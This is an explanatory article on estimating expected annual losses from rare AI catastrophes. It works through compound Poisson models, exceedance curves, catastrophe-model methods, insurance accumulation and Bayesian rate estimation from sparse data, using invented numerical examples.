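# Estimating expected losses from rare AI catastrophes when frequency and severity are both uncertain

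## What an expected loss is and what is uncertain in it

An expected loss is the average harm from a hazard over some period, usually a year. To compute one, an analyst multiplies the harm from each possible outcome by its probability and adds the results. Insurers base premiums on expected losses, and engineers compare them with the price of a safeguard. In principle, the same calculation works for AI catastrophes, such as a cyberattack that a model carries out without supervision or a biological weapon that someone builds with a model's help.

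The *expected annual loss* combines the event rate and severity. The *event rate*, written λ, is the average number of events of a defined kind per year. *Severity* is the harm that one event does. Both are poorly known. Few or no such events have happened, so there is no long record from which to estimate the rate. The largest possible losses may account for most of the average loss, and they are the ones with the least evidence.

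### Risk as a list of scenarios

Much of engineering starts from the definition of risk in Kaplan and Garrick's *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (1981). They split the analysis of any risk into three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. They define the risk as a table with one line for each scenario an analyst can think of, giving its description, its probability and a measure of its damage. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) applies this definition to AI, where the scenarios are events that AI causes or makes worse.

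Kaplan and Garrick objected to the common shorthand that risk is probability times consequence. A one-in-a-thousand chance each year of losing $1 trillion has the same expected loss as a certain loss of $1 billion every year, but a government cannot budget for the possible trillion-dollar loss the way it can for the steady one. Kaplan and Garrick proposed reporting a curve that gives the chance of exceeding each level of damage (an exceedance curve), and a family of curves when those chances are themselves in doubt. In *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, Paté-Cornell (2025) similarly argues that an average is useful to a decision maker who cares about average losses, but is not enough for one who puts extra weight on the extremes.

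The average is still useful as one summary among several, partly because expected losses add up. The expected loss from cyberattacks plus the expected loss from engineered pathogens equals the expected loss from both, even if the two dangers are linked. High percentiles do not generally add in this way. The average also has a simple unit, which TU Delft's textbook chapter *Definition of Risk* gives as euros per year when damage is in euros and probability is per year.

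### From single events to an annual total

A single probability is enough for a scenario that can happen only once. But events of the same kind can recur within a year, and each can do a different amount of harm. The standard way to handle this is the compound Poisson model, which actuaries use for insurance claims.

The model has two parts. Events arrive independently of one another at a constant average of λ per year, so that the number in a given year, N, follows a Poisson distribution: the chance of exactly n events is e^(−λ) × λⁿ / n!. Each event then does some amount of harm, X, which varies from event to event around a mean severity μ. The total for the year is

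S = X₁ + X₂ + … + X_N,

with S = 0 in a year without events. It is a sum of a random number of random losses.

Its average takes two steps. Suppose first that the number of events is known to be n. The total then has an average of n × μ, because each of the n events contributes μ on average. Now let n vary. The average of n × μ over all possible years is μ times the average number of events, and that number is λ. So

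expected annual loss = λ × μ.

Suppose observers record two AI-related events in five years that each cause at least $1 billion in damage, an observed rate of 0.4 events per year. If we assume, for the arithmetic only, that 0.4 is the true rate and that such events cost $3 billion on average, the expected annual loss is 0.4 × $3 billion = $1.2 billion.

Few years would have a total loss close to that figure. With λ = 0.4, the Poisson formula gives a 67% chance of a year with no event and therefore no loss, a 27% chance of one event, and a 6% chance of two or more. The variance of the annual total, the usual measure of its spread, equals λ times the average of the *squared* severity. Squaring gives very large losses much more influence on the spread than on the mean.

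The average loss equals λ × μ as long as mean severity is the same however many events occur. The number of events does not have to follow a Poisson distribution. If a flaw in one widely used model causes a cluster of events in some years and none in others, the bad years are worse, but the average loss is still λ × μ. The formula fails when severity rises or falls with the number of events. For example, if the same emergency services have to respond to every event, each event may do more damage in years with many events. Multiplying the average number of events by the average severity of an event that occurs alone would then understate the average loss.

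### Chance variation and uncertainty about parameters

Even when λ and μ are known, as assumed so far, the loss in a particular year is unpredictable. This unpredictability is *chance variation*, or aleatory uncertainty. *Uncertainty about parameters* means not knowing the value of a fixed quantity such as λ. It is one form of epistemic uncertainty, or lack of knowledge.

Two coins illustrate the difference. One is known to be fair. The other has a fixed but unknown bias, and every bias from "always tails" to "always heads" seems equally likely. For a single toss, the right probability of heads is one half for both coins. Kaplan and Garrick distinguished them by asking what share of 10,000 tosses would be heads. The fair coin has about a 95% chance of landing heads between 4,900 and 5,100 times, while every total from 0 to 10,000 is equally likely for the coin of unknown bias.

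The chance of ten heads in a row is also different: 1 in 1,024 for the fair coin and 1 in 11 for the other, which may be strongly biased towards heads. Every toss shares the same unknown bias, so an error in estimating it does not average out over many tosses. Similarly, an insurer that covers a thousand firms against AI-related losses can average away much of the luck of individual claims if they are independent. But if the true rate is three times the one it assumed, it has charged too little for all thousand policies.

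For AI, Touzet and colleagues judge the uncertainty to be largely epistemic. They point to the lack of historical data, outside researchers' lack of access to the models' internals, and the way developers make the systems. Training fits billions of numbers to data, so developers, unlike aircraft designers, have no blueprint from which to predict behaviour. Some of this uncertainty also depends on what the person making the estimate knows. Kaplan and Garrick describe a man in Los Angeles who would have said it was safe to reach into his mailbox because he did not know that someone had put a rattlesnake in it. Anyone who knew about the snake would have disagreed. A developer and an outside analyst may likewise estimate different expected losses for the same model, even if both calculate correctly.

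An analyst describes an unknown parameter with a probability distribution, called the *prior* before the data are taken into account and the *posterior* afterwards. To get the posterior, the analyst uses Bayes' theorem, multiplying the prior probability of each possible value by the chance that this value would have produced the data, then rescaling so that the results sum to one. For the coin of unknown bias, a first toss that lands heads makes biases towards heads more credible, and the probability of heads on the next toss rises from 1/2 to 2/3. After ten heads in a row it is 11/12. Kaplan and Garrick apply the method to turbine failures at a power plant. Their prior draws on knowledge of the design and the record of similar plants, and the new evidence is the plant's own count of failures over its years of operation. The prior hardly matters when the plant's record is long, but it matters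 a good deal when the record is only two events in five years.

### What counts as a catastrophe

A rate is meaningful only once we define which events it counts. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, provides one such definition in a law that requires disclosures from developers of the largest AI models. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) gives its effective date as January 1, 2026. The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets the threshold for catastrophic risk at a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or that causes over $1 billion in property damage and losses.

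To meet the act's definition, a loss must be large enough, and the model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaped the control of its developer or user, or acted without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or to a crime such as murder or theft. A billion-dollar loss from an error in an AI trading system would probably fall outside the definition. So would a billion dollars lost through thousands of unconnected small frauds, because no single fraud reaches the threshold.

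Developers' own thresholds vary widely. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company uses to meet its legal duties, stays close to the Californian figures, with a threshold of more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property damage or losses, from one incident, but it does not count serious injuries. OpenAI (2026) introduced it in May and kept the separate *Preparedness Framework* as the foundation for managing the most serious risks. The *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. This definition dates from April 2025 and may change, since the company is rewriting the document, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has no numerical threshold for catastrophic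 risk. It uses the term in its plain meaning and gives existential threats and the destabilization of global systems as examples.

An event rate estimated for one of these definitions cannot simply be used for another. Every $300 billion event also exceeds $1 billion, so the rate above the lower threshold must be at least as high, but how much higher it is has to be estimated from evidence. The term "damage" also refers to property damage in the Californian act but to economic damage in general in the *Preparedness Framework*.

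The thresholds also list deaths and money separately, but a single expected loss requires converting one into the other. Economists usually derive the conversion from what people pay to avoid small risks. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one death on average. That sum is the *value of a statistical life*. At $10 million per life, 50 deaths count the same as $500 million in damage. The Californian threshold implies $20 million per casualty if it is read as an exchange rate, which its drafters may not have intended, and OpenAI's higher threshold implies something like $100 million. The choice of value can therefore change the total several times over. It is also doubtful whether a value derived from small risks applies to an event that would kill a large share of the people paying to avoid it.

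The alternative is to record each kind of harm separately. Kaplan and Garrick allow damage to have several dimensions, and they reproduce a table for a 1,000-mile rail shipment of spent nuclear fuel that gives the probability that at least a given number of people each receive at least a given dose of radiation. The chance that anyone receives at least the smallest dose in the table is about 12 in a million. The chance that at least 1,000 people each receive at least 1,000 times that dose is about 2.6 in a million. With this approach, nobody has to decide how many small doses equal one large one. However, two options may have no clear ranking if one threatens more lives and the other more property.

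### Two events in five years

The invented example counts only money, and its threshold of $1 billion is close to California's. It would leave out an event that killed 60 people and did $200 million in damage. The record contains only two events in five years, so the expected annual loss is uncertain in several ways.

The true rate may be far from 0.4 per year. The Poisson formula gives about an 8% chance of exactly two events in five years if the rate is 0.1 per year, and about the same if it is 1 per year. For a rate of 0.4, the chance is 27%. So rates across a tenfold range could plausibly have produced this record. With the assumed mean severity of $3 billion, the expected loss would be between $0.3 billion and $3 billion a year over that range.

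The size of the next event is even harder to estimate. The definition sets a minimum loss of $1 billion but no maximum. Suppose that 99 events in 100 cost $3 billion on average and the remaining one costs $500 billion. The mean severity is then about $8 billion. At a rate of 0.4 events a year, the expected annual loss is $3.2 billion, compared with $1.2 billion if the $500 billion event is left out. A record of only two events would have a 98% chance of including no $500 billion event. Severity distributions are called heavy-tailed when rare, very large losses account for most of the average.

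Projecting the past five years onto the next assumes that the rate of events is constant. Paté-Cornell warns that past events may not represent future ones, and gives the example of a country that has been stable so far but may still face a revolution. AI systems, their uses and the defences against them change faster than most countries do. The timing of events can also cast doubt on a constant rate. Two events in the fifth year would be stronger evidence against it than one in the first year and one in the third. Suppose the rate had instead doubled every year, with the same two events expected over the five years. The rate for the sixth year would then be about 2.1 events, about five times the 0.4 obtained by dividing two by five.

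## Combining a frequency curve with a damage function

The invented record of two events in five years, each causing at least $1 billion in damage, gives very little information about how large the next event might be. Insurers have a similar problem with earthquakes and hurricanes. A city may have had only one destructive earthquake in its recorded history, before most of its present buildings existed. Insurers therefore estimate a *frequency curve*, which gives the number of events per year above each size, and a separate *damage function*, which gives the loss that an event of a given size would cause today. They then combine the two.

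### From an earthquake to a loss

A catastrophe model is a computer program that makes this calculation for thousands of possible events. The modeller starts with an *event set*, a catalogue of earthquakes or storms that could happen, each with a location, a size and an annual rate. For each event, the program calculates the *intensity* at every site, such as the strength of shaking under a building or the wind speed at its roof. Intensity depends on distance as well as size, so a large earthquake far away may shake a building less than a small one nearby.

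*Exposure* is the list of buildings at those sites, with each building's location, construction, use and value and, for an insurer, the terms of each policy. *Vulnerability* is the share of its value that a given type of building loses at a given intensity. The *loss* from the event is that share multiplied by the building's value, summed over all the buildings.

Suppose, with invented figures, that one earthquake in the set has a rate of 0.002 per year and shakes a town with $4 billion of brick buildings and $10 billion of timber ones. The shaking costs the brick buildings 20% of their value and the timber ones 5%. The loss is $0.8 billion + $0.5 billion = $1.3 billion, so this earthquake adds 0.002 × $1.3 billion = $2.6 million to the expected annual loss. The program repeats this calculation for every other event in the set and adds the results.

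The main advantage is that each step can use its own evidence. Seismologists have long records of small earthquakes and geological traces of large ones, engineers can examine damaged buildings in other countries, and insurers know which properties they cover. If the town doubles in size, the modeller only needs to update the exposure.

### The area under the exceedance curve

With many events, the sum becomes an integral. Let F(s) be the number of events per year larger than s, and D(s) the damage that an event of size s does. Events with sizes between s and s + ds occur f(s) ds times a year, where f(s) = −dF/ds is the steepness with which the frequency curve falls at s. Each of them costs D(s), so

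expected annual loss = ∫ D(s) f(s) ds.

This equals λ × μ, because the integral of f(s) over all sizes is the event rate λ and the average of D(s) over the events is the mean severity μ.

An analyst can also work with losses directly. The *loss exceedance curve*, G(x), gives the number of events per year that cost more than x. The area under it is the expected annual loss:

expected annual loss = ∫₀^∞ G(x) dx.

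We can see why by numbering the dollars in each loss from the first upwards. Every event that costs at least $1 billion includes a billionth dollar, and no smaller event does, so on average that dollar is lost G($1 billion) times a year. Adding up these frequencies over all the dollars gives the area. We can derive the same result algebraically by writing D(s) as the integral of 1 from 0 to D(s), substituting that into the first formula, and integrating over s before x. For each x, the integral over s then includes only events with D(s) > x, whose frequency is G(x).

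In the invented example of two events in five years, every event costs at least $1 billion, so G(x) equals the event rate of 0.4 a year for every loss below $1 billion. The area under the curve up to that point is $0.4 billion a year. If mean severity is $3 billion, as assumed earlier, the expected annual loss is $1.2 billion. The remaining $0.8 billion is the area beyond $1 billion, where two events provide little information about the curve's height.

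### An invented outage

One example is an outage at a company whose AI model thousands of other firms use. The size of the event is its length in days, and all the figures are invented. Outages longer than 1, 3, 10 and 30 days occur 0.2, 0.05, 0.01 and 0.002 times a year, respectively. Outages lasting exactly 1, 3, 10 and 30 days cause $0.1 billion, $0.5 billion, $3 billion and $15 billion of damage. The damage passes $1 billion somewhere between 3 and 10 days, so outages that cause more than $1 billion happen at most 0.05 times a year. They could account for at most an eighth of the 0.4 events a year in the main example.

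The number of outages per year in each band is the difference between the frequencies at its two ends. Outages of 1 to 3 days, for instance, occur 0.2 − 0.05 = 0.15 times a year. The damage from an outage within a band is unknown, but it lies between the damage figures at the two ends.

| Length of outage | Outages per year | Damage at lower end | Damage at upper end | Annual loss, lower end | Annual loss, upper end |
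|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 days | 0.15 | $0.1 billion | $0.5 billion | $15 million | $75 million |
| 3–10 days | 0.04 | $0.5 billion | $3 billion | $20 million | $120 million |
| 10–30 days | 0.008 | $3 billion | $15 billion | $24 million | $120 million |
| Over 30 days | 0.002 | $15 billion | $100 billion or $1 trillion | $30 million | $200 million or $2 billion |
| Total | 0.2 | | | $89 million | $515 million or $2.3 billion |

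Without the last band, the totals are $59 million and $315 million, about a factor of five apart. An analyst could narrow that gap by estimating frequency and damage at more outage lengths, such as 5 and 20 days. But the last band has no upper end until someone chooses one. If the worst outage costs $1 trillion, outages that occur once in 500 years make up 86% of the upper total.

The upper figures are limits rather than best estimates, because they are calculated as if every outage of more than 30 days were as costly as the worst one. The true average loss for these outages depends on how fast their frequency falls as they get longer, which is estimated by fitting the tail of the frequency curve.

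The area under the loss exceedance curve gives the same lower total, $89 million a year. The first $0.1 billion of loss occurs 0.2 times a year and contributes $20 million. The next $0.4 billion occurs 0.05 times a year and adds $20 million, the next $2.5 billion occurs 0.01 times a year and adds $25 million, and the next $12 billion occurs 0.002 times a year and adds $24 million. Raising the worst case from $100 billion to $1 trillion adds a strip $900 billion wide and 0.002 high, or $1.8 billion a year.

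Catastrophe modellers usually calculate this by simulation and store the result in a *year loss table*. For the outage, a program might simulate 100,000 versions of next year. In each version, it draws a number of outages, then a length and a loss for each outage, and records the total loss. Most years would have no loss. About 20,000 simulated outages would last more than a day, and about 200 of them more than 30 days. The average of the annual totals is the expected annual loss, and the share of years with a total above $10 billion is the chance of losing more than that in a year.

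The table can include outages that come in clusters instead of following a Poisson distribution, and an analyst can combine it year by year with a table for another hazard. But it needs many simulated years. A table with only 1,000 years would contain about two outages of more than 30 days on average, and would have a 14% chance of containing none. Simulating more years reduces this sampling error, but not the uncertainty in the frequency curve itself.

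### How a steep damage function makes a heavy tail

The last band matters so much because damage rises about as fast as frequency falls. In *Indirect identification of damage functions from damage records*, Steinhäuser, Rybski and Kropp (2015) studied this relationship using 1,225 floods between 1950 and 2008 that had damage estimates in an international disaster database. Damages varied widely, up to around $10 billion, and the frequency of floods costing more than x fell roughly in proportion to 1/x.

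Losses with this pattern have a *tail index* α of about 1. The frequency of losses above x falls as x^(−α), so a low α means a heavy tail. If α is 1 or less, the average loss is infinite unless something limits the size of losses.

Flood heights themselves can be much better behaved. Suppose the chance that a flood rises more than s above some threshold is e^(−s/γ), where γ sets how quickly higher floods become rare. This is an exponential tail, and its average is finite. Now let damage also grow exponentially with height, as D₀ × e^(ks). Damage exceeds x when the height exceeds ln(x/D₀)/k, and putting that height into the first formula gives

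chance of damage above x = (x/D₀)^(−1/(kγ)).

Damage therefore follows a power law with a tail index of 1/(kγ), although the hazard has no heavy tail. If every extra metre makes a flood ten times rarer and ten times as costly, each metre contributes the same amount to the expected loss, and the tail index is 1. If damage grows only fivefold per metre, each metre contributes half as much as the one before, and the index is 1.4. If damage grows twentyfold, each metre contributes twice as much as the one before, and the index is below 0.8.

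Steinhäuser and colleagues worked backwards from recorded flood damages to the damage function that could have produced them. The result depends on which curve they fit to the damages. A curve that falls off faster than a power law also fits, and it implies that damage grows only as about the square or cube of flood height, which makes the average loss finite. Any real damage function also levels off once the water has ruined everything within reach. So their data do not show that flood losses have an infinite average, but they do show how much the average depends on the shape of the damage function, which few places have enough floods to measure.

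The invented outages have the same property in a less extreme form. As the length rises from 1 day to 30 days, the frequency falls by a factor of 100 and the damage rises by a factor of 150. The tail index is therefore about 1.35 for lengths and about 0.92 for losses. If the pattern continued forever, the average length would be finite, but the average loss would be infinite without a loss cap.

It is hard to know whether the damage from a real outage would rise this steeply. Firms can postpone a day's work and catch up later, but after a few weeks some would run out of cash or lose their customers, and their suppliers would suffer too. However, many firms would have switched to another provider by then, which would reduce the damage from each further day.

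### What plays the part of intensity and exposure for AI

For an AI outage, intensity could be its length and the share of requests that fail. For a faulty model update, it could be the share of wrong answers and the time until someone notices. Exposure is the amount and value of the work that depends on the model. Vulnerability is how much of that value a firm loses, which depends on whether it has a backup and whether people check the results.

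Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, propose a simple version for insurers. The report appeared in July, and its lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a business that develops safety standards for insuring AI. Its many co-authors come from insurers, universities and AI developers. They calculate expected loss as severity × probability × usage, and they would like to measure usage by the number of calls to a model or the amount of text it processes, rather than by a customer's revenue. If a system fails once in 10 million calls, each failure costs $20,000 and the customer makes 50 million calls a year, the expected annual loss is $100,000. (These numbers are invented.)

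AI use changes so quickly that leaving it out of the analysis could reverse the apparent trend in incidents. Trout and colleagues combined public reports, lawsuits and company disclosures into an index of incidents, and compared it with an index of AI use. Between 2023 and 2025, incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%, but use grew roughly nineteenfold, so the incident index still almost quadrupled. Expected annual loss depends on the total number of incidents, rather than the number per unit of use. The result is rough, because it is based on three annual figures and the incident index mixes actual harms with misuse that companies blocked.

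A better exposure measure would require data on how many deployed agents would stop if a major model developer or cloud company failed, but nobody collects this systematically. According to Trout and colleagues, three developers supply more than 80% of the market for the general-purpose models that AI agents run on, and three cloud companies provide about 60% of the computing services. Market share is a poor substitute for the missing data because most developers of AI applications keep a backup with a second provider.

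Earthquake modellers can calculate the intensity of shaking separately from the vulnerability of buildings, because a collapsing house does not make the ground shake harder under the next one. This separation fails when one AI agent passes a false instruction to another, which passes it on. The intensity at one firm then depends on the vulnerability of others, so the modeller has to calculate intensity and vulnerability together.

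The hazard can also change within months. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find unknown security flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The model changed the risk of cyberattack without malfunctioning. It also helped defenders. Mozilla used it to check the Firefox browser and shipped 423 security fixes that month, compared with 258 in all of 2025. A catastrophe modeller would have had to revise both the event set and the estimated vulnerability of the software within weeks.

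### Losses that accumulate through shared providers

Insurers call it *accumulation* when many policies suffer losses from the same cause. Suppose 1,000 firms each have a 1% chance per year of an AI failure that costs $3 million. The expected total is $30 million a year. If the failures are independent, about ten firms suffer one in a typical year and the total stays fairly close to $30 million. If all the firms depend on one model and fail together, they lose nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $3 billion in the other. The average is the same in both cases unless a joint failure costs each firm more than a separate one would.

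RAND's *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (September 2026) identifies five mechanisms through which AI could make losses accumulate across different types of insurance. It examines reported incidents, US lawsuits, state laws and insurers' filings. Misinformation dominated the incidents, and the lawsuits concentrated on intellectual property. The frequency of such cases is weak evidence of how often a shared provider will fail.

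Trout and colleagues list six sources of accumulation. Three are shared dependencies on cloud companies, model developers, and widely used applications and tools. Two would affect otherwise separate systems at the same time: a court ruling or new law that widens liability, and a weakness common to almost all AI models. The sixth is harmful behaviour that emerges when large numbers of agents interact. They note that researchers have mostly found the technical weaknesses before anyone exploited them at scale, and that quick updates shorten the time a flaw can do damage.

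In *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures*, Bolivar reports that the reinsurance broker also warns that flaws in widely used models could cause losses in many industries and countries at once, which existing methods struggle to model. CyberCube, which sells risk models to insurers, sorts possible AI catastrophes into six families of events in *AI Catastrophe Risk*. It expects their losses to fall under several types of policy, including cyber, professional liability and directors' liability. Such a classification can be the start of an event set, which also needs a rate for each event.

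In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world. Trout and colleagues put the US losses at some tens of billions of dollars, although most affected firms were running again within days. In the invented example, only an outage of more than 30 days costs that much. An estimate based only on an outage's length, and not on how many firms it affects or what they use the software for, could therefore be far too low.

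### The $100 billion scenario

The worst case in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* is an AI disaster with about $100 billion in direct damage. It could cost the US economy several trillion dollars over five years if insurers withdrew cover, firms stopped adopting AI, regulators reacted harshly and investors pulled out.

Trout and colleagues arrived at these figures by analogy. They cite two stress tests from Cambridge University's Centre for Risk Studies, one from 2014 about malicious code hidden in software and one from 2015, with Lloyd's of London, about a cyberattack on the US power grid. They also cite the attacks of September 11, 2001. Insurers responded by excluding terrorism from many policies, which grounded aircraft and halted construction projects until the government stepped in. Trout and colleagues put the cost of the attacks at about $150 billion in 2026 dollars, including $56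 billion for lost lives and property.

The total cost of the attacks was less than three times the direct damage. In the AI scenario, it would be around 30 times the direct damage if "several trillion" means three trillion. September 11 is good evidence that withdrawing insurance can make a disaster worse, but it does not support a multiple that large. That multiple is based on the two cyber scenarios, which are hypothetical and more than ten years old.

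Trout and colleagues also argue that the largest losses per incident are rising. In 2022, an Air Canada chatbot invented a refund policy, and the airline had to honour it. In 2025, a solar company sued Google, claiming that false statements in Google's AI search results had lost it contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. The suit seeks at least $110 million, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026). More recent lawsuits blame chatbots for deaths and could settle for millions or tens of millions of dollars each.

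These are selected cases, and some of the sums are claims that no court has accepted. The largest loss on record also tends to grow as the number of incidents rises, even if the distribution of losses stays the same, just as the tallest of 400 people is usually taller than the tallest of 100. The argument that more capable systems take on more consequential work is plausible, but testing it would require the losses from all incidents, including the small ones. PYMNTS reports that some people in the industry consider the warnings overblown and part of a campaign to sell AI insurance.

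Incident counts cannot substitute for loss data either. Martin Eling, an insurance economist at the University of St. Gallen, found annual growth of 29.7% to 62.2% in four databases of AI incidents and lawsuits. He warned against treating these rates as estimates of insured losses, because they also reflect wider use of AI and changes in reporting, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Why AI Risks Are Harder to Insure Than Traditional Cyber Risks*.

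The $100 billion disaster is a *stress scenario*, a described event with an estimated loss but no estimated frequency. Insurers use such scenarios to check whether they could survive a particular event, however likely it is. Calculating an expected loss also requires a frequency. If a disaster of this size happens once in 100 years on average, its direct damage adds $1 billion to the expected annual loss. If it happens once in 10,000 years, it adds $10 million. Specialist insurers put the potential liabilities of the largest AI companies at tens if not hundreds of billions of dollars, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. Those estimates also need a frequency before they can be used to calculate an expected loss.

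A single scenario gives only one point on the exceedance curve, even if its frequency is known. If events causing at least $100 billion in losses occur once in 1,000 years, the expected annual loss is at least $100 million, but smaller and larger events could make it many times higher. Trout and colleagues call on modellers to go beyond narratives and estimate the losses that AI events would exceed once in 100 or 250 years, as modellers already do for cyberattacks.

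Nuclear power offers some hope that such estimates are possible without a long record. Its early insurers estimated about one serious accident per 400 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year), while a government report from the same period estimated one per 20,000. A later study found that the insurers' estimate was the right order of magnitude. For an accident of any given cost, the two frequencies give expected losses that differ by a factor of 50.

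## Estimating a rate from a handful of events or none

Analysts need a frequency for a stress scenario before they can include it in an expected annual loss. For common events, they can estimate the frequency by counting, so 300 house fires in ten years gives a rate of 30 a year. If only two events have occurred, the count could easily have been one or four by chance. If none have occurred, counting gives a rate of zero, and therefore an expected loss of zero however bad the event would be. Analysts usually address this by giving the unknown event rate λ a prior distribution and updating that distribution with Bayes' theorem, so that years without an event lower the estimate without reducing it to zero.

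### Two events and the gamma distribution

If events follow a Poisson distribution, the chance of n events in t years is e^(−λt) × (λt)ⁿ / n!. The part that depends on λ is λⁿ × e^(−λt). The most convenient prior has the same form. It is the *gamma distribution*, whose density is proportional to λ^(a−1) × e^(−bλ) and whose mean is a/b, where the analyst chooses a and b. Multiplying the prior by the chance of the data gives

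λ^(a−1) e^(−bλ) × λⁿ e^(−λt) = λ^(a+n−1) e^(−(b+t)λ).

This is another gamma distribution, with a + n in place of a and b + t in place of b, so

posterior mean = (a + n) / (b + t).

The prior has the same effect as an earlier record of a events in b years. Zhao, Gerasimou and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Learning for the Robust Verification of Autonomous Robots*, write the posterior mean as a weighted average of the prior mean and the observed rate n/t, with weights b/(b+t) and t/(b+t). If b is one year and t is five years, the prior mean gets a sixth of the weight.

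An analyst with no earlier record may want a prior that adds very little. A common choice is the *Jeffreys prior*, with a = 1/2 and b = 0, which gives the same answer whether the analyst works with the rate or with the average wait between events. In the invented example of two events in five years, each causing at least $1 billion in damage, the posterior then has a = 2.5 and b = 5. Its mean is 0.5 events a year, and there is a 90% chance that the rate lies between about 0.11 and 1.11.

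A *flat prior*, which treats all rates as equally likely (a = 1 and b = 0), gives a mean of 0.6 instead of 0.5. With two events, the choice between these two priors changes the mean by much less than the width of the interval.

### No events in five years

Now suppose the five years had contained no events. The classical approach is to find the highest rate still compatible with the record. The chance of no events in five years is e^(−5λ), which falls to 5% when 5λ is about 3, so the 95% upper bound is 3/5 = 0.6 events a year. This is the *rule of three*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend it to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication. After n operations without one, the upper bound on its probability is 3/n.

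| Events per year | Two events in five years | No events in five years |
|---|---|---|
| Observed rate | 0.4 | 0 |
| Mean with Jeffreys prior | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Mean with flat prior | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Classical 95% upper bound | 1.26 | 0.6 |

The three estimates for the record with no events span a factor of six. With n = 0, the posterior mean is a/(b + t), and the two means differ only because the flat prior contributes one imaginary event to the numerator and the Jeffreys prior contributes half of one. A small enough a would bring the mean arbitrarily close to zero. The classical bound uses no prior. It means that a rate above 0.6 would have had less than a 5% chance of producing a record with no events, not that the rate has a 95% chance of being below 0.6.

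Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, conclude that supposedly neutral priors are not neutral when no event has happened. They recommend basing the prior on whatever the analyst knows. In their example, 167 patients receive a new contrast agent for X-ray imaging and none has a serious reaction. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8%. But the old agent caused reactions in 0.15% of patients, and a doctor might think it 95% likely that the new one's rate is below 0.75%. With a prior based on those two figures, the posterior mean is 0.022% and the 95th percentile is 0.11%, about a sixteenth of the rule-of-three bound. AI catastrophes have no equivalent of the old contrast agent, so any informative prior has to come from tests, analogies or specialists' judgements.

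Using the upper bound to be on the safe side can also backfire. The same article describes a newborn who tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder after about 13,000 other babies had correctly tested negative. Setting the false-positive rate at its upper bound of 3 in 13,000 makes a false alarm more likely, so the baby's chance of having the disorder is only about 2%. With the posterior mean of 1 in 14,000, the chance is about 5%. Similarly, a government that ranked hazards by their upper bounds would put one that hasn't happened in five years (upper bound 0.6 a year) ahead of one with a well-established rate of 0.3 a year, even if its best estimate for the first was only 0.1.

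Adding separate upper bounds also gives too pessimistic a total. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining rule-of-three figures makes the result more pessimistic than the stated 5% level. Suppose an analyst lists ten kinds of AI catastrophe, none of which has happened in five years. Ten separate bounds of 0.6 add up to 6 events a year, but counting all ten kinds together gives a bound of 0.6 from the same record. Posterior means have this problem too: ten Jeffreys means add up to 1 event a year, compared with 0.1 for the combined count. The analyst can avoid this by choosing a prior for the total rate and then dividing that prior's a among the ten kinds.

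### Bounds from part of a prior

Few people could defend a complete prior for the rate of AI catastrophes, but some could defend a single statement about the rate, such as being 90% sure that it is below a certain level. *Conservative Bayesian inference* searches the infinitely many priors that fit this statement for the one that leads to the least favourable conclusion given the data.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, apply this method to self-driving cars. They put the rate for human drivers in the United States at 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles. They then ask how far the cars must drive without a fatality before an assessor can be 95% confident that the cars are at least as safe as human drivers. The assessor starts out 90% sure that the cars are at least 100 times safer.

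The worst prior that fits this belief has two points. It puts the 90% at exactly 100 times safer than human drivers, because an even safer car would be more likely to produce a clean record. It puts the other 10% just above the human rate, where an unacceptable car is hardest to tell from an acceptable one. The odds that the cars are safe enough start at 9 to 1 and have to reach 19 to 1. Each clean mile multiplies them by about e^(1.08 × 10⁻⁸), so the cars need 69 million clean miles. If the assessor starts only 10% sure, the odds start at 1 to 9 and the cars need 476 million. The classical method requires 275 million in both cases.

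The assessor's initial belief limits what the method can conclude. That belief does not distinguish between rates below one hundredth of the human rate, so no number of event-free miles can show that the cars are more than 100 times safer than human drivers.

The same calculation works for events per year. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an assessor is 80% sure that billion-dollar AI events happen at most 0.05 times a year. After five years without one, the worst-case prior gives weights of 0.8 × e^(−0.25) = 0.62 to the low rate and 0.2 × e^(−2) = 0.027 to a rate just above 0.4, so the assessor can be 96% confident that the rate is no higher than 0.4. One event in those five years would reduce that confidence to 7%, even if the assessor had ruled out rates below 0.001, because the worst-case prior would then put the 80% at 0.001, the allowed rate at which an event is least likely.

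An expected loss depends on the mean rate, which needs a separate bound. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments*, derive one from a single number, the assessor's initial probability θ that a catastrophic failure is impossible. Adapted to t years without an event, their argument gives

mean rate ≤ (1 − θ) / (θ × e × t), where e ≈ 2.718.

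After five years without an event, the limit is 0.074 events a year if θ, the prior probability that the event is impossible, is 50%, and 0.008 if θ is 90%. In a simulation of an underwater robot, a θ of 90% led to an estimate about three times the true failure probability. It is hard to see what evidence would make anyone 90% sure that a given AI catastrophe is impossible.

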